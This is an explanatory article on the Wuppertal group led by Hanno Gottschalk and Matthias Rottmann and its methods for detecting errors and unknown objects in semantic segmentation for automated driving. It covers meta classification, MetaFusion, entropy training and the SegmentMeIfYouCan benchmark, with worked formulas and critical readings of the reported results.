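# Hanno Gottschalk's Wuppertal group and its methods for safe machine perception

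## The group, its members and the problem they took up

Hanno Gottschalk is a mathematician at the Technical University of Berlin (TU Berlin). During twelve years at the University of Wuppertal, he built up a group that studies the mistakes image-recognition networks make in automated driving. Such a network turns a camera picture into a map showing where the road, pavement, pedestrians and cars are. The group wanted to know when that map is wrong, and how a car's computer could notice while driving, without the correct answer to compare it with. Matthias Rottmann, Robin Chan, Kira Maag and Svenja Uhlemeyer did much of the work with Gottschalk and some without him.

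### A fixed list of classes

Drawing such a map is called semantic segmentation, which means assigning every pixel of an image to one of a fixed list of classes. A neural network learns to do this from pictures whose pixels people have already labelled. One popular driving dataset has 19 classes, including roads, cars and pedestrians. Chan told Ostermann (2024), in *We want to know the limits of the algorithm*, that 19 classes are not enough for the real world, but that adding more is difficult because of the complexity and the amount of data needed.

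The network also labels objects that belong to none of the classes it learned. Uhlemeyer (2023), in *Unsupervised Open World Recognition in Computer Vision*, shows how a network trained on German city streets labeled pictures from the coasts of Croatia and Malta, where pedestrians were crossing the road with a boat. The training data contained no boats, and the network had to label every pixel, so it assigned the boat's pixels to classes it knew, such as fence, pedestrian and car. Chan (2022), in *Detecting Anything Overlooked in Semantic Segmentation*, gives the more worrying example of children's toys on the street, and argues that a network designed with no option to reject must fail on an unknown object, however well it is trained.

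An out-of-distribution (OoD) object, in the sense used here, belongs to none of the classes the network was trained on, as with the boat. A car in Asia that looks unlike a German car is an example of domain shift instead, because the class is known and only its appearance has changed. New kinds of object can also appear in familiar places. Germany admitted e-scooters to its roads in June 2019, and any list of classes drawn up before then lacked them.

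Perception systems can also misclassify objects from known classes, and the planning software then works from the wrong class. Maag (2021), in *Prediction Rating and Performance Improvement for Segmentation Networks by Time-Dynamic Uncertainty Estimates*, cites the 2018 Uber accident, in which a car struck a pedestrian crossing the street. The sensors had detected something seconds earlier, but the system classified it variously as a car, a bicycle and "other". Because the class kept changing, the system could not determine a consistent path for the pedestrian, and it misjudged the speed because it had classified the pedestrian as a vehicle.

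### Doubt at a pixel, overlap of a region

The network computes a score for each class at each pixel. A function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities by raising the number e to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of all the results. The probabilities at a pixel, called its softmax output, sum to one. By default, the network assigns the pixel the class with the highest probability, even if that probability is low.

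Normalised entropy measures how spread out the softmax output is. For K classes with probabilities p₁ to p_K it is

E = −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + … + p_K ln p_K) / ln K

which is 0 when all the probability sits on one class and 1 when every class has an equal share. Take a pixel with three possible classes: road at 0.5, car at 0.3, person at 0.2. The three products, with their signs reversed, are 0.347, 0.361 and 0.322. They add up to 1.030, and dividing by ln 3, which is 1.099, gives about 0.94. That is close to the maximum, and yet the finished map just shows road. Had the probabilities been 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01, the map would show road as well, with an entropy of about 0.10. The map throws this difference away. Much of the group's work consists of keeping it and putting it to use. (The number of classes matters for the scale. With sixteen further classes at zero, the first pixel's entropy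 drops to 0.35.)

Entropy is not reliably high on boats and toys, so a threshold on it is not enough to detect them. Softmax probabilities sum to one whatever the camera is pointing at, and a network can assign nearly all of that probability to "car" for something it has never seen. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Wasserstein-Based Evidential Uncertainty for Out-of-Distribution Segmentation* (Brosch, Eldesokey and colleagues, 2026) starts from the observation that common softmax-based scores remain overconfident on OoD objects.

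Pixels are also an awkward unit because driving decisions depend on objects. The group mostly works with segments, also called components, which are connected regions of pixels that share a predicted or true label. Two parked cars whose outlines touch form a single segment, because semantic segmentation does not distinguish between objects of the same class. Maag's thesis also covers instance segmentation, a related task that identifies each object separately.

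The group grades a predicted segment by its intersection over union (IoU) with the true region, which is the area where the two overlap divided by the total area they cover. If the network marks 100 pixels as a person, the real person covers 80, and 60 pixels belong to both, the two regions cover 120 pixels in total and the IoU is 0.5. A false positive is a region the network reports that is not there, and a false negative is a real region it misses. The IoU threshold for a false positive is a convention. Maag counts a predicted segment as a false positive only if its IoU is exactly 0, and a predicted instance if its IoU is below 0.5. Under the rule for segments, a large predicted region that overlaps a real pedestrian by one pixel counts as correct, so error rates based on this rule can leave out very inaccurate predictions.

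### How the group formed

Gottschalk worked in other fields before he turned to street scenes. According to *Hanno Gottschalk (TU Berlin) on Automated Driving Using AI*, a profile by the Berlin mathematics research centre MATH+, he took his doctorate in Bochum in 1999 and qualified as a professor in Bonn in 2003 with work on quantum field theory. He worked at Siemens Energy from 2007 to 2011, then became associate professor of stochastics, the mathematics of chance, at Wuppertal. His research there included the reliability of mechanical components and the uncertainty of AI. He also led the university's interdisciplinary centre for machine learning and its institute for mathematical modelling, IMACM. In April 2023 he moved to TU Berlin as professor of "Mathematical Modeling of Industrial Life Cycles".

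Rottmann, the other senior figure, has a background in computational physics. In his Wuppertal thesis, *Adaptive domain decomposition multigrid for lattice QCD*, Rottmann (2016) developed fast solvers for the very large systems of equations that arise when physicists compute the strong force between quarks on a grid of points. The thesis's library record lists no supervisor, but the Mathematics Genealogy Project's *Andreas Frommer* lists Rottmann among the doctoral students of Frommer, a Wuppertal mathematician. In *Matthias Rottmann*, his entry in the computer-science bibliography dblp, the papers on lattice physics begin in 2014 with Frommer as co-author, and Gottschalk's name first appears in 2018. So Rottmann joined Gottschalk as a colleague, having done his doctorate in another subject.

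Three joint preprints came out in 2018. The last, in November, introduced meta classification, which predicts whether a segment is right or wrong without using the true labels. Two of its six authors, Fabian Hüger and Peter Schlicht, appear in Chan's acknowledgements as supervisors at Volkswagen Group Research. Volkswagen was a partner in the research from early on and contributed funding.

"Gottschalk's Wuppertal group" is a convenient label for researchers from at least two teams, who did not all work under one professor. In the acknowledgements of the 2021 thesis, Maag thanks an "AI Group" made up of the Applied Computer Science group and the Stochastics group, and separately thanks Frommer for a place in his research group.

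### Three doctoral theses

Maag was the first to finish a thesis, in August 2021. Gottschalk and Rottmann supervised it, and Volkswagen paid for part of the work. Earlier meta classification had used single images. Because a car films continuously, Maag tracked each segment from frame to frame and used its history to judge how far to trust it. If a tracked pedestrian disappears for a few frames and then reappears, the gap suggests that the network overlooked the pedestrian in those frames.

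Maag has been Junior Professor of Visual Analytics at Heinrich Heine University Düsseldorf since 2024. The paper by Brosch and colleagues comes from the same university, and its first author took a master's degree in mathematics at Wuppertal. To counter overconfidence, the network in the paper gives each class an amount of evidence, which may be zero, instead of probabilities that must sum to one. With C classes, the uncertainty is C divided by the sum of C and the total evidence. For 19 classes, the uncertainty is 1 with no evidence and 0.1 with 171 units of evidence. An unfamiliar object should produce little evidence for any class, but whether it does depends on the training, and the best training objective differed between the two network designs tested.

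Chan joined the group after an internship at Volkswagen under Schlicht and Hüger, which led to a post as research assistant. Gottschalk supervised Chan's thesis, dated February 2022, and Rottmann co-supervised it. Funding came partly from a Volkswagen contract on decision rules in semantic segmentation and partly from KI Absicherung ("Safe AI for Automated Driving"), a project of the German Federal Ministry for Economic Affairs and Energy.

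In street images, people fill few pixels and road fills many, so a network trained on them tends to favour road when the class is unclear. Chan changes only how the final class is chosen from the network's output. The usual rule picks the most probable class. The maximum likelihood rule picks the class for which the observed features are most typical, which amounts to dividing each probability by how common the class is and picking the largest result. Suppose a pixel gets 0.90 for road and 0.10 for person, while road makes up 30% of all pixels and people 1%. The quotients are 3 and 10, so the rule labels the pixel as a person. This rule misses fewer real people but also detects people who are not there, and Chan uses meta classification to remove these false detections.

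Telling the system that missing a person is worse than a false alarm requires someone to specify how much worse, and Chan argues that putting an explicit number on this raises serious ethical difficulties. The second half of the thesis moves from rare objects to unknown ones. It includes entropy training, which retrains a network so that its softmax output becomes nearly uniform on out-of-distribution (OoD) objects.

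After the doctorate, Chan joined Barbara Hammer's machine learning group in Bielefeld. Bielefeld University's project page, *Out-of-Distribution Detection via Generative Modeling of Deep Latent Representations*, dates the work there to 2022–2024 and lists North Rhine-Westphalia's KI-Starter programme as its funder. Chan probably moved to TU Berlin afterwards. An undated personal page, *Dr. ROBIN CHAN*, online by April 2025, lists a postdoctoral post there under the name of Gottschalk's professorship. A Bielefeld University staff page still listed Chan as a postdoc in January 2026, but it is probably out of date, since its list of papers stops in 2024.

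Uhlemeyer started with no prior knowledge of neural networks, according to the thesis, and submitted it in March 2023, again under Gottschalk and Rottmann. The funding came from KI Delta Learning, another project of the same federal ministry. Chan wanted the network to notice an unknown object, and Uhlemeyer asked what should happen afterwards. Bottles, balls and tree stumps only need to be recognised as obstacles, but boats, animals and e-scooters may appear often enough to be worth learning as new classes. Uhlemeyer's first method groups suspicious-looking segments by visual similarity and retrains the network with each group as a new class, without anyone labelling the new objects by hand. A bibliographic page, *Svenja Uhlemeyer*, lists publications up to 2024, including a later version of this work, but no employer, and Uhlemeyer's present post is not clear from the public record.

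### What Gottschalk led and what the others built

Because the same two people supervised all three theses, outsiders cannot tell exactly whose idea was whose, though author lists help somewhat. Gottschalk is an author of the original papers on meta classification, where Rottmann is first author, and on entropy training, where Chan is. He is not an author of SegmentMeIfYouCan, the 2021 benchmark that brought component-level evaluation (scoring a method by the regions it finds, misses or falsely detects) into the group's work. Chan is its first author and Rottmann its last. Uhlemeyer reports playing a major part in making its datasets, including filming, searching the web and labelling, and in designing its website. Credit for any influence the benchmark has had belongs to Chan, Rottmann, Uhlemeyer and their co-authors elsewhere, and extending it to Gottschalk would need further evidence.

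Rottmann was publishing on these questions without Gottschalk well before that. dblp lists a 2019 paper with Marius Schubert on rating the quality of segmentations, a 2020 paper with Philipp Oberdiek and Gernot Fink on finding and retrieving OoD objects, and later work on spotting errors in human labels. When he gave his inaugural lecture in October 2023, he had a team of nine doctoral students, according to IMACM's *Inaugural lecture of PD Dr. Matthias Rottmann* (2023). The team, the ACM AI Lab, has had its own federal funding through a junior research group named UnrEAL. The University of Wuppertal's *I don't yet see AI replacing humans* reports that Osnabrück University appointed Rottmann Professor of Practical Computer Science and Digitisation in August 2025 and that his Wuppertal projects run until 2028.

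Gottschalk has continued working without Rottmann. He developed a second method for learning new classes with Uhlemeyer and two other co-authors, and worked on video datasets of OoD objects with Maag, Chan, Uhlemeyer and Kamil Kowol. In Berlin he has turned to vision-language models, which learn from pairs of images and texts. He told MATH+ that they make perception more stable and robust. He has also kept up old ties. ML Anthology's *Gottschalk, Hanno* lists a 2026 conference paper on the reliable detection of empty space, written with Maag and Tobias Riedlinger, one of the proofreaders of Chan's thesis.

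## Meta classification: judging which predicted segments are wrong

In *Prediction Error Meta Classification in Semantic Segmentation*, Rottmann, Colling and colleagues (2018) used the softmax output from which a segmentation map is computed to predict which of the map's segments are wrong. A car's computer has this output but no correct map to compare its own with. Their method, which later papers call MetaSeg, leaves the segmentation network unchanged. It computes a few dozen numbers for each predicted segment and puts them into a simple statistical model fitted on images with known labels.

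### From heat maps to a verdict

The method begins with two heat maps, which show how spread out the softmax output is at every pixel. One uses the normalised entropy. The other uses the probability margin:

D = 1 − highest probability + second-highest probability

D is large when the top two classes have similar probabilities. The pixel with road at 0.5, car at 0.3 and person at 0.2 has D = 0.80, while a pixel with 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01 has D = 0.03. With 19 classes, a pixel split evenly between two of them has the maximum D of 1 but an entropy of only 0.24. That may be why D predicted IoU better than entropy did. For the stronger of the two networks tested, a segment's mean D had a correlation of −0.85 with its IoU, against −0.70 for mean entropy.

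Both measures are high along the edge of almost any segment, even a correct one, because the exact line between classes such as road and pavement is hard to place. The method therefore separates a segment's interior (the pixels whose eight neighbours all belong to the segment) from its boundary (the segment's remaining pixels). It averages each heat map over the interior, the boundary and the whole segment, which gives six numbers per segment.

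Three more numbers are the pixel counts of the segment, its interior and its boundary. Dividing each of the first two by the third gives two measures of how compact the segment is. For example, a 10 by 10 square and a 4 by 25 strip both have 100 pixels, but the square has 36 boundary pixels and a ratio of 2.8, while the strip has 54 and a ratio of 1.9. Shape matters because false predictions are often ragged, as Maag, Rottmann and Gottschalk (2019) noted in *Time-Dynamic Estimates of the Reliability of Deep Semantic Segmentation Networks*. Four products of average uncertainty and compactness bring the total to 15, and the remaining numbers are the average probabilities of each class over the segment.

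Logistic regression turns these inputs, x₁ to xₙ, into a probability q that the segment overlaps a real region of the same class at all, so that its IoU is above 0:

q = 1 / (1 + e^−(w₀ + w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ))

The weights w are the ones that minimise this loss over the training segments, where y is 1 if the IoU is above 0 and 0 if it is not:

loss = −Σ [y ln q + (1 − y) ln(1 − q)] + λ(|w₁| + … + |wₙ|)

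The preprint has a misprint in the second logarithm; this is the standard form. For a false segment, a q of 0.9 adds 2.30 to the loss and a q of 0.2 adds 0.22. The λ term pushes the weights of unhelpful inputs to zero. When Rottmann and colleagues weakened this term step by step, the first input to receive a nonzero weight was the average margin in the interior.

Meta regression uses the same inputs in a linear formula to predict the IoU itself. A slight adjustment to the IoU avoids penalizing a segment when other predicted segments cover the rest of the object.

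### Results on streets and brain scans

Rottmann and colleagues tested MetaSeg on the 500 validation images of Cityscapes, a dataset of German street scenes. The stronger network predicted 45,194 segments that had an interior, and 11,331 of them, about a quarter, were false. The main score is the AUROC, the probability that a method ranks a random correct segment above a random false one, so guessing gives 50%. MetaSeg reached 87.7%, and entropy alone reached 77.9%. MetaSeg's accuracy was 81.9%, compared with 74.9% for always answering "correct".

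At the default cut-off, the model caught about 6,850 false segments and missed 4,480, or four in ten. The accuracy figure implies that it also flagged roughly 3,700 real segments, so about a third of its flags were mistaken. Moving the cut-off reduces one type of error and increases the other. The flags are useful to a car's planning software, but they are far from reliable.

Meta regression explained 75% of the variation in IoU for this network and 81% for a lighter one designed for mobile devices. Entropy alone explained 49% for both.

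These figures leave out segments without an interior, such as a strip two pixels wide. The same filter removed 19% of all segments in a video dataset that Maag and colleagues used.

To see whether the approach works outside traffic, Rottmann and colleagues applied it to BraTS2017, a set of brain scans with labelled tumours. With a network that processes the scans slice by slice, the AUROC was 91.9%, against 86.7% for entropy alone. Accuracy rose only from 88.3% to 89.4%, because 88% of the predicted segments were correct, so always answering "correct" would already score 88%. Entropy was also a much better guide to quality here than on street scenes, so the other inputs had less to add.

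### Bad weather and a rival predictor

In all these tests, the training and test segments came from the same dataset. Kang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Failure Prediction to Component Selection in Semantic Segmentation*, fitted a version of MetaSeg on 300 Cityscapes images, then applied it unchanged to other Cityscapes images and to ACDC, a dataset of streets in fog, rain, snow and darkness. The AUROC was lower on ACDC than on Cityscapes for all three of their segmentation networks. For DeepLabV3, it fell from 84% to 71%.

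Kang and colleagues also compared MetaSeg with another failure predictor. They used each method to discard the 10% of segments it rated most likely to be false in each image, then measured the share of remaining segments that were false. With DeepLabV3 on Cityscapes, this share was 24.7% for MetaSeg and 24.5% for the other predictor. On ACDC, it was about 57% for both. Across twelve combinations of network and image set, the other predictor did better in ten, and neither was clearly better in the remaining two.

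The competing method is also a logistic regression on size, shape and probability features, so it is a form of meta classification too. The result is therefore evidence against the inputs chosen in 2018 more than against meta classification itself. MetaSeg did beat a ranking by the entropy of the competing method's forecast in all twelve cases, but that ranking is a weak baseline. It keeps segments with low entropy, including those forecast to be almost certainly false.

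Neither team compared MetaSeg with an ensemble, a group of separately trained networks whose disagreement indicates uncertainty. Rottmann and colleagues suggested adding heat maps from a related technique, Monte Carlo dropout, which runs one network many times with random parts switched off. That would probably improve the predictions, but it would also require more computing in the car.

Even with better inputs, the method can only rate segments the network has predicted. *Detecting and Learning the Unknown in Semantic Segmentation* (2022) gives the example of an obstacle on the road that the network has labelled as road. The obstacle has no segment of its own to rate, because it is part of a large road segment that is mostly right. Something else has to propose missed objects first, and meta classification can then remove the bad proposals.

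### MetaFusion: more people, fewer false alarms

In *MetaFusion* (2019), Chan, Rottmann and colleagues get their extra proposals from the maximum likelihood rule, and they measure how common each class is separately for every position in the image:

chosen class = the class y with the largest p(y | image) / p(y at this position)

The denominator is the share of training images that have class y at that pixel. Walls, fences and poles are about as rare as pedestrians, so the rule would favour them too. Chan and colleagues therefore first merge the 19 classes into eight broad categories, including "human".

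The computer then draws two maps, one with the usual rule and one with the maximum likelihood rule. If a human segment in the second map overlaps one in the first, the network had already detected that person, and the computer keeps the first map's labels. Human segments that appear only in the second map are candidates for people the first map missed. A meta classifier rates each candidate, and those rated false revert to the first map's labels. The classifier uses gradient boosting, a series of small decision trees in which each tree corrects the errors of the ones before it.

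The counts below are for human segments in the Cityscapes validation images.

| Decision rule | Missed, lighter network | False alarms, lighter network | Missed, stronger network | False alarms, stronger network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual rule | 839 | 865 | 679 | 774 |
| Maximum likelihood | 476 | 4,885 | 421 | 3,003 |
| MetaFusion | 553 | 1,606 | 508 | 1,272 |

With the lighter network, the maximum likelihood rule adds about 11 false alarms for every missed human segment it recovers. MetaFusion adds 2.6, and a version with a milder correction for class frequency adds 1.7. Total errors still rise, from 1,704 under the usual rule to 2,159. MetaFusion's trade-off is worthwhile only if missing someone is judged at least 2.6 times as bad as a false alarm.

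The method helps less when the network is better. A more confident network produces fewer segments on which the two rules disagree, which leaves fewer examples for training the meta classifier. In the mildest setting tested on the stronger network, MetaFusion produced 4.3 false alarms per recovered segment, compared with 3.6 for the adjusted rule alone.

Chan and colleagues also found that the classifier relied most, by a wide margin, on whether the candidate bordered on a bicycle. This clue makes sense for cyclists but is less obviously helpful for a pedestrian stepping out between parked cars.

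### Adding time and depth

Maag's video work keeps the 2018 task and adds each segment's history to the inputs. The tracking algorithm shifts a segment from the previous frame by its most recent movement and matches it with an overlapping segment of the same class in the current frame. If a segment disappears, the algorithm extrapolates its path to find it again a few frames later. The meta classifier receives the segment's numbers from the current frame and up to ten earlier ones.

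Maag and colleagues tested this on VIPER, a dataset of scenes from the computer game GTA V, and on KITTI, which contains footage of real streets in Karlsruhe. The best AUROC was 86.0% on VIPER and 88.7% on KITTI. They report a gain of 5 percentage points over the single-frame linear method of 2018.

A good part of that gain comes from replacing logistic regression with gradient boosting rather than from using video. On KITTI, with human labels for training, logistic regression reached its best AUROC, 85.1%, with a single frame. Gradient boosting did better but gained little from longer histories. On VIPER, which has far more labelled data, every model did best with more than one frame, so earlier frames do carry some information. Small segments have few earlier frames to draw on, though. The average segment lasted only 4.4 frames, while those with at least 1,000 interior pixels lasted about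 20.

Only 142 of the 12,223 KITTI images had labels, so Maag and colleagues also trained the meta models on labels generated by a stronger network. Gradient boosting trained this way explained 86.9% of the variation in IoU, compared with 87.0% with human labels. A developer with a strong but slow network could use it to label training data for a fast network's error checker.

Like MetaFusion, the method in *False Negative Reduction in Semantic Segmentation under Domain Shift using Depth Estimation* (Maag and Rottmann, 2022) aims to reduce the number of missed objects. A second network estimates depth from the single camera image, and a third uses only this depth map to separate road users from background. Where the third network finds a road user but the ordinary segmentation shows background, the method assigns the pixel the most probable road-user class. Meta classification then removes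 false segments.

The networks were trained on Cityscapes and also tested on three other datasets. One mixes city streets, country roads and motorways, another has small obstacles on the road, and the third shows traffic in India. At equal precision (the same share of reported segments that are real), the method found up to 13 percentage points more of the true segments on the unfamiliar datasets and at most 2.7 points more on Cityscapes. The depth map helped most where the camera images looked least like the training data. However, the outlines became less exact, and on Cityscapes the mean IoU over all classes fell by 4 to 6 points.

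One of the two depth estimators made the results worse when combined with a weaker segmentation network on A2D2, the dataset that includes country roads and motorways. The area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises performance over all cut-offs, dropped from 49% to 42%. Maag and Rottmann then retrained only the meta classifier, using about 100 labelled A2D2 images, and the score rose to 83%. The neural networks had not changed, so the meta classifier had failed to transfer. The weak ACDC results of Kang and colleagues may have a similar cause, since they too used a meta classifier trained only on Cityscapes. Retraining itself is easy, but somebody must first collect and label images from the new place.

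### Learning new classes from bad predictions

A low predicted IoU can also mean that the image contains something the network was not trained to recognize. In *Towards Unsupervised Open World Semantic Segmentation*, Uhlemeyer, Rottmann and Gottschalk (2022) use meta regression to find such regions and train the network on them to recognize new classes.

The method treats segments with a predicted IoU below 0.5 as suspicious. A network often breaks an unknown object into pieces, for example by labelling a bus as part truck and part car, so the method joins neighbouring suspicious segments into one object and crops it from the image. An image classifier turns each crop into 1,920 numbers describing its appearance. The method reduces these to two, so each crop becomes a point on a plane, close to those of similar-looking objects. A dense cluster of points becomes a new class.

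The pixels of the clustered objects receive the new class as their label, and the network trains on these images. To stop it from forgetting the old classes, the training also includes earlier images and penalises changes in the softmax output for those classes. The method still depends indirectly on human labels, because the image classifier was trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs.

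Uhlemeyer and colleagues tested this by withholding classes from a network and checking whether it could learn them later. They also tried guardrails, which are a class in A2D2 but not in Cityscapes. For comparison, they trained networks on human labels for all classes.

| New class | IoU without human labels for it | IoU with human labels |
|---|---|---|
| Person | 39.8% | 72.9% |
| Bus | 44.7% | 76.7% |
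| Car | 81.3% | 94.9% |
| Guardrail | 46.1% | 74.6% |

Most of the new classes needed fewer than 100 images. Learning people or buses hardly lowered the score on the known classes, but learning guardrails lowered it by almost 4 points. The guardrail network had also first trained on human labels for the known classes in A2D2, and without this step the guardrail score was 20.9%.

People were difficult because the network often labelled them as background, such as road. The quality estimate did not mark those regions as suspicious, so these people stayed out of the cluster and the automatic labels were poor. When Uhlemeyer and colleagues used better labels, from a network already trained on the class, the score for people rose to 59%, but the score for buses did not improve. They call the method highly experimental and advise against letting a safety-critical network change without supervision.

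### Checking the human labels

The methods described so far treat the labels as correct. *Automated Detection of Label Errors in Semantic Segmentation Datasets via Deep Learning* (Rottmann and Reese, 2022) uses meta classification to find errors in the labels. If the network predicts a person where the labels show none, and the meta classifier gives that segment a high probability of being correct, the labels may be wrong. A human reviewer then checks the image.

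They checked the 200 highest-ranked candidates in the Cityscapes training set and another 200 in the validation set, and confirmed 115 and 106 label errors, respectively. The ranking saves a lot of work. In a test with 166 labels deliberately removed, a reviewer who checked every disagreement between one network and the labels would have gone through 2,244 candidates to find 127 of the missing labels. With meta classification, the reviewer would have found 96 by checking 266 candidates.

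*LMD* (Riedlinger, Schubert and colleagues, 2023) extends both uses to lidar, which measures distances with laser light. Its add-on estimates the quality of the boxes an existing detector draws around objects and can also point to errors in the annotations. It adds very little computing time, whereas methods that sample many predictions slow the detector considerably.

*Learning to Detect Label Errors by Making Them* (Penquitt, Riedlinger and colleagues, 2025) drops the hand-made features and trains a neural network to find errors deliberately added to correct labels. These errors are deleted objects, objects given the wrong class, and invented objects. Of 3,106 such errors in Cityscapes, the new network found 2,975 and the method of Rottmann and Reese found 1,029. About a third of the errors were invented objects, which the older method cannot detect because the segmentation network predicts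 nothing there.

The new network's lead was much smaller on real errors. It found 70% of the 459 known errors in the Cityscapes validation set, while the older method found 60%. With either method, a reviewer would have to look at about 15 proposals for each real error. The artificial test favoured the new network, which had trained on exactly the same kind of damage. Penquitt and colleagues compiled the 459 real errors by reviewing proposals from these same two methods, so the real test leaves out any errors that both missed.

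## Finding unknown objects: entropy training and component-level evaluation

Meta classification alone misses obstacles that the network has labelled as road. In *Entropy Maximization and Meta Classification for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Semantic Segmentation*, Chan, Rottmann and Gottschalk (2020) retrained the network to make such obstacles stand out in its softmax output. They continued training it on street scenes but mixed in photographs of unrelated things, for which it was trained to spread its probability evenly over all classes. A patch of high entropy on the road then suggests an unknown object.

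The photographs came from COCO, a large collection of everyday pictures with labelled objects. They served as proxies for unknown objects, which nobody can list in advance. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich had published this idea in 2019 as outlier exposure, and most early work of this kind treated a whole image as known or unknown. Chan and colleagues applied the idea to individual pixels. Other researchers had already tried this on street scenes, using the unlabelled objects in Cityscapes as proxies.

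### A loss with two parts

On a street pixel, the loss is the usual one and depends only on the probability of the true class. On a COCO pixel there is no true class, so the loss averages over all K classes:

street loss = −ln p_true

proxy loss = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_K) / K

total loss = (1 − λ) × average street loss + λ × average proxy loss

Suppose a network with three classes processes a COCO image. A pixel with probabilities of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01 has a loss of about 3.08, because the logarithm of 0.01 is a large negative number and is counted twice. A pixel with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 has a loss of about 1.17. The lowest possible loss is ln 3, or about 1.10, reached when each class has a probability of one third.

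An even split also gives the highest entropy, so maximising the entropy directly would have the same goal, but the proxy loss corrects confident mistakes much faster. Training adjusts the scores that go into softmax, and the slope of the proxy loss with respect to a class's score is p − 1/K. For the class at 0.98, this slope is 0.65, while the slope of the entropy is only 0.09 and shrinks towards zero as the network becomes more certain.

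Chan and colleagues retrained an already trained network for four passes through the 2,975 Cityscapes training images. Each pass also included 297 COCO images, drawn at random from 46,751 that showed no people, cars or other Cityscapes classes, so the retraining used at most 1,188 of them. The weight λ was 0.9, which strongly favours the proxy loss, but mean IoU on Cityscapes fell only from 0.90 to 0.89. A weaker network lost more, from 0.80 to 0.76, even though its λ was only 0.25.

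The main test was LostAndFound, a set of 1,203 images of German streets with crates, pallets, tyres, toys and sometimes children on the road. Retraining lowered the median normalised entropy on road pixels from 0.02 to 0.01 and raised it on the objects from 0.29 to 0.59. The area under the precision-recall curve rose from 0.46 to 0.76. Only 0.7% of the pixels belong to unknown objects, so random guessing would score about 0.007. Chan and colleagues tracked this score on the test images during retraining and reported its peak, which may make it slightly optimistic, but the score had levelled off by then.

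### From uncertain pixels to objects

To detect objects, the method flags every pixel whose normalised entropy exceeds a cut-off and joins neighbouring flagged pixels into regions. A cut-off of 0.3 does not flag a pixel whose predicted probability is split evenly between road and pavement (entropy 0.24), but it flags one split evenly between three classes (0.37). Lower cut-offs damaged the ordinary segmentation too much.

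Many flagged regions are false alarms, and a meta classifier removes most of them. It is a logistic regression on 83 numbers per region, including the mean and variance of the entropy. As in the earlier work, a flagged region counts as correct if it overlaps a real object at all.

| Method on LostAndFound | Entropy cut-off | False alarms | Missed objects | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original network | 0.6 | 158 | 1,084 | 1,242 |
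| Original network | 0.3 | 7,349 | 218 | 7,567 |
| Retrained network | 0.3 | 8,068 | 191 | 8,259 |
| Original network with meta classifier | 0.3 | 412 | 302 | 714 |
| Retrained network with meta classifier | 0.3 | 290 | 308 | 598 |

Chan and colleagues compare the last row with the first, which shows the original network at the cut-off where it makes the fewest errors. Total errors fall by 52% and missed objects by about 70%, while false alarms rise from 158 to 290.

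Most of this improvement comes from the meta classifier, which brings the errors down to 714 without any retraining. Retraining then removes another 122 false alarms and hardly changes the number of missed objects. Retraining matters more at stricter cut-offs. At a cut-off of 0.5, with the meta classifier used in both cases, it reduces missed objects from 686 to 447 but raises false alarms from 94 to 145.

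The meta classifier also had an advantage that it would not have in a car. To rate each region, Chan and colleagues fitted it on all the other regions in the LostAndFound test set, with their true labels. LostAndFound takes many frames from a small number of video scenes, so the classifier probably learned from the same object in a neighbouring frame. Both 714 and 598 are therefore likely to be too low for an unfamiliar road. This problem does not affect the rise from 0.46 to 0.76, which involves no meta classifier.

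### SegmentMeIfYouCan

LostAndFound has only nine kinds of object, all filmed in clear weather, and its labels treat children as unknown objects but not adults. Chan, Lis and colleagues (2021), in *SegmentMeIfYouCan*, built a more varied benchmark at Wuppertal, EPFL in Lausanne and ETH Zurich. It has two datasets:

- RoadAnomaly21 has 100 street scenes collected from the web, with 262 unknown regions of 26 kinds, such as animals and unusual vehicles. They can be anywhere in the picture.
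- RoadObstacle21 has 327 photographs from Switzerland and Germany, some taken at night or in snow, with 388 obstacles of 31 kinds, such as stuffed toys, sleighs and tree stumps. Only the road area counts.

The test labels are secret. Researchers send in their predictions, and the organisers score them and publish a leaderboard.

Chan, Lis and colleagues score regions as well as pixels, because a pixel score can be high even when a method misses many small objects. They adapted the adjusted IoU (sIoU) from the 2018 paper on meta classification. For each real object, they take all predicted regions that touch it and compute:

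sIoU = pixels shared by the object and those predictions / pixels in either, leaving out pixels of other real objects

Suppose a predicted region of 100 pixels covers two objects of 49 pixels each, with two pixels of road between them. The ordinary IoU for each object is 49/100, or 0.49. The sIoU leaves the other object's 49 pixels out of the total, which gives 49/51, or 0.96. With a detection threshold of 0.5, both objects would count as missed under the ordinary IoU, although the prediction is almost perfect. Locating the area a car must avoid matters much more than determining whether it contains one or two boxes.

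False alarms need a separate measure, region precision, which is the share of a predicted region's pixels that lie on real unknown objects. An object counts as found if its sIoU is above a threshold τ, and a predicted region is a false alarm if its precision is τ or lower. The F1 score combines the counts:

F1 = 2 × found / (2 × found + missed + false alarms)

The final region score averages F1 over eleven values of τ from 0.25 to 0.75.

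### A high pixel score and a low region score

On RoadAnomaly21, entropy training reached 85.5% for the area under the precision-recall curve but only 34.5% for the region F1. Some of this gap comes from using different measures. But when Chan, Lis and colleagues computed F1 over pixels, it was 77.4%, still 43 points higher than the region F1.

The pixel and region scores differ for two reasons, object size and false alarms. The unknown objects fill between 0.5% and 40% of an image, and a large animal close to the camera can outweigh dozens of small objects in the pixel score but counts only once in the region score. At a τ of 0.5, entropy training found 147 of the 262 regions and reported 421 false ones, for an F1 of 294/830, or 35.4%. A meta classifier might have removed some of the false regions, but the benchmark test used the entropy alone.

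Entropy training still had the best scores of the ten methods tested on RoadAnomaly21. The runner-up reached 56.4% on pixels, and no other method got above 12.9% on regions. Entropy training also had the best scores on RoadObstacle21, with 85.1% on pixels and 54.2% on regions. It took about one second per image on the test hardware, roughly as long as an ordinary prediction, while Monte Carlo dropout on another network took almost 20 seconds.

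It did not lead on every dataset. On a cleaned-up version of LostAndFound without people and bicycles, a method that digitally repaints the road and looks for differences scored slightly higher on pixels, 83.0% against 77.9%. On a smaller selection of LostAndFound images with refined labels, SynBoost, which compares the photograph with an artificial version generated from the segmentation map, scored 64.9% against 44.3%.

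The region scores also depend on information that a car would not have. The default procedure gives each method the cut-off with the best pixel F1 on the test labels. It also discards predicted regions smaller than 500 pixels on RoadAnomaly21 and 50 on RoadObstacle21, sizes based on the smallest real objects. Removing this filter makes almost no difference for entropy training on RoadAnomaly21, but it raises the number of false regions from 1,503 to 9,624 for a simple threshold on the highest softmax probability on RoadObstacle21.

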